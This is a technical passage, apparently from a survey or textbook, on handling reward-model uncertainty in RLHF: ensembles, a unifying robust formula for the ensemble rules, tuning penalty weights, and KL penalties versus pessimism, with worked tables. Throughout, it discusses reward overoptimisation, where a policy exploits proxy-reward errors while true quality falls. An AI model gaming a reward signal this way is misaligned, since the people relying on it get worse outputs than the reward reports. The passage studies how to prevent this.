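*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises results from Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensemble members can share failure modes in practice too. They also found that taking the minimum of the members' rewards can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated. According to *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, they found that ensembles work better when the members differ from the start of pretraining, but few developers can afford to pretrain several language models just to measure uncertainty.

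A single network can also learn to output a mean and a spread for each response. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does this, and during RLHF it compares each new response with the reward distributions of recently sampled ones. This encourages the policy to stay where the reward model's uncertainty is low. However, if the policy drifts slowly, the recent samples may drift with it, and a strange response may no longer stand out.

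### One formula for the ensemble rules

Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the ensemble's distribution of rewards with a worse one, but pays η times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

r̃ = −η·log(average of e^(−r/η) over the ensemble).

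r̃ approaches the mean of the rewards as η grows and their minimum as η approaches zero. If the rewards are normally distributed, r̃ is exactly their mean minus a penalty of 1/(2η) times their variance.

Suppose eight of ten members give a response a reward of 1 and two give it 0. The mean is 0.8 and the sample variance is 0.18.

| η | Exact r̃ | Mean − variance/(2η) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
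| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.98 |

At small η the variance formula gives a value far below 0, the lowest reward any member gives. Real ensembles often have only three to ten members, which makes the variance hard to estimate. With five members and normal errors, the standard error of the variance estimate is 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default, because the exact formula is biased upwards in small samples and sensitive to single low scores. They report no experiments, and their formula does not correct errors the members share.

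### Choosing the penalty weight

In the linear case, f has a formula, but for a neural reward model the developer has to tune c, and the right value depends on how far the policy will move. Suppose a training run produces three checkpoints, and we know their true gains over the baseline.

| Checkpoint | Estimated gain | Uncertainty | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| middle | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
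| late | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.30 |

If c is below 0.5, the late checkpoint has the highest penalised reward, so the rule picks it and makes the policy worse. Between 0.5 and 1.25, the rule picks the middle checkpoint, the best one. Between 1.25 and 2 it picks the early checkpoint, and above 2 it returns the baseline.

If the penalty is too small, uncertainty and proxy reward both keep rising during training while ratings from people or a gold model fall. A penalty that is too large keeps uncertainty flat, but the responses don't improve because the policy barely moves away from the references.

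Zhang and colleagues use both signs to choose b² from four values (1, 5, 10 and 15). They pick the value for which uncertainty stabilises late in training and the best checkpoint has the highest reward on validation prompts. If the validation reward comes from the proxy itself, the second criterion favours a small penalty, because a less constrained policy can always reach a higher proxy reward. The choice must then depend mainly on whether uncertainty stabilises.

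The largest value of b they tried was √15 = 3.9, far below anything the linear theory would allow. The textbook ellipsoid for 4,096 features and nearly even comparisons requires b to be about 130. If M_D used feature differences, 3.9 would be about the width of an ordinary 95% interval for a single response chosen in advance. So a penalty small enough to allow useful learning is too small to provide the simultaneous coverage that the guarantee depends on.

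Hahami and colleagues offer the weight 1/(2η) as a default that needs no tuning. With η = 0.05 the weight is 10, so a standard deviation of 0.3 lowers the reward by 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1 lowers it by 10. The default relies on accurate uncertainty estimates from the reward model, whereas a tuned weight can compensate for estimates that are consistently too small. They acknowledge that tying the weight to the KL coefficient is a simplification, because limiting the policy's movement and guarding against errors in the reward are separate purposes.

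The most reliable way to tune c would be to collect new human comparisons of the checkpoints' responses. This is not strictly offline, but comparing four or five checkpoints takes far fewer labels than training a reward model. Using a second reward model trained on held-out comparisons requires no new labels, though that model may share the first one's errors.

### Whether a KL penalty is a form of pessimism

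Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers may already be using pessimism without a confidence set. They cite InstructGPT, whose training penalised the policy for moving away from the original model. In their view, this penalty keeps the policy within the coverage of the data, and their theory provides a rationale for using it.

The argument works if the compared responses come from the starting model π_0. Responses that π_0 rarely gives are then rare in the data, so both penalties discourage them. But a KL penalty depends only on how likely π_0 was to give a response, regardless of how often people compared it.

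Suppose π_0 can give three responses to a prompt, some of the data come from other models, and η = 0.1. The uncertainties are measured relative to response A.

| Response | Probability under π_0 | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | KL penalty only | KL penalty and pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 83% |
| B | 49.9% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.5% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1% | 15% |

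People have hardly compared B with anything, so its true reward could be as low as −0.4. With only a KL penalty, the policy gives B almost every time, because π_0 already gave it half the time. Changing η to strengthen the penalty never brings B's probability below 49.9%, because B has the highest estimate. C is almost certainly better than A, but the policy almost never gives it because π_0 rarely does. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rule would choose C, whose lower bound is 0.45.

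The KL term can also penalize changes that have no effect on quality. For example, if π_0 opens 1% of its answers with a certain phrase and the new policy always does, that adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 to the KL divergence.

Xiong and colleagues use both penalties, and the experiments also suggest that a KL penalty alone is not enough. PPO lost to AdvPO on both datasets with human labels, although the two methods had the same KL coefficient. In the 2023 ensemble study, only using both kinds of penalty stopped overoptimization under PPO.

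One advantage of a KL penalty is that it doesn't depend on the reward model's uncertainty estimates being accurate. In the omitted-feature example with 10,000 comparisons, a pessimistic rule without KL would pad every answer. If π_0 pads 5% of its answers and η = 0.2, a KL penalty alone limits padding to 19% of answers, and the average loss is 0.07 instead of 0.48.
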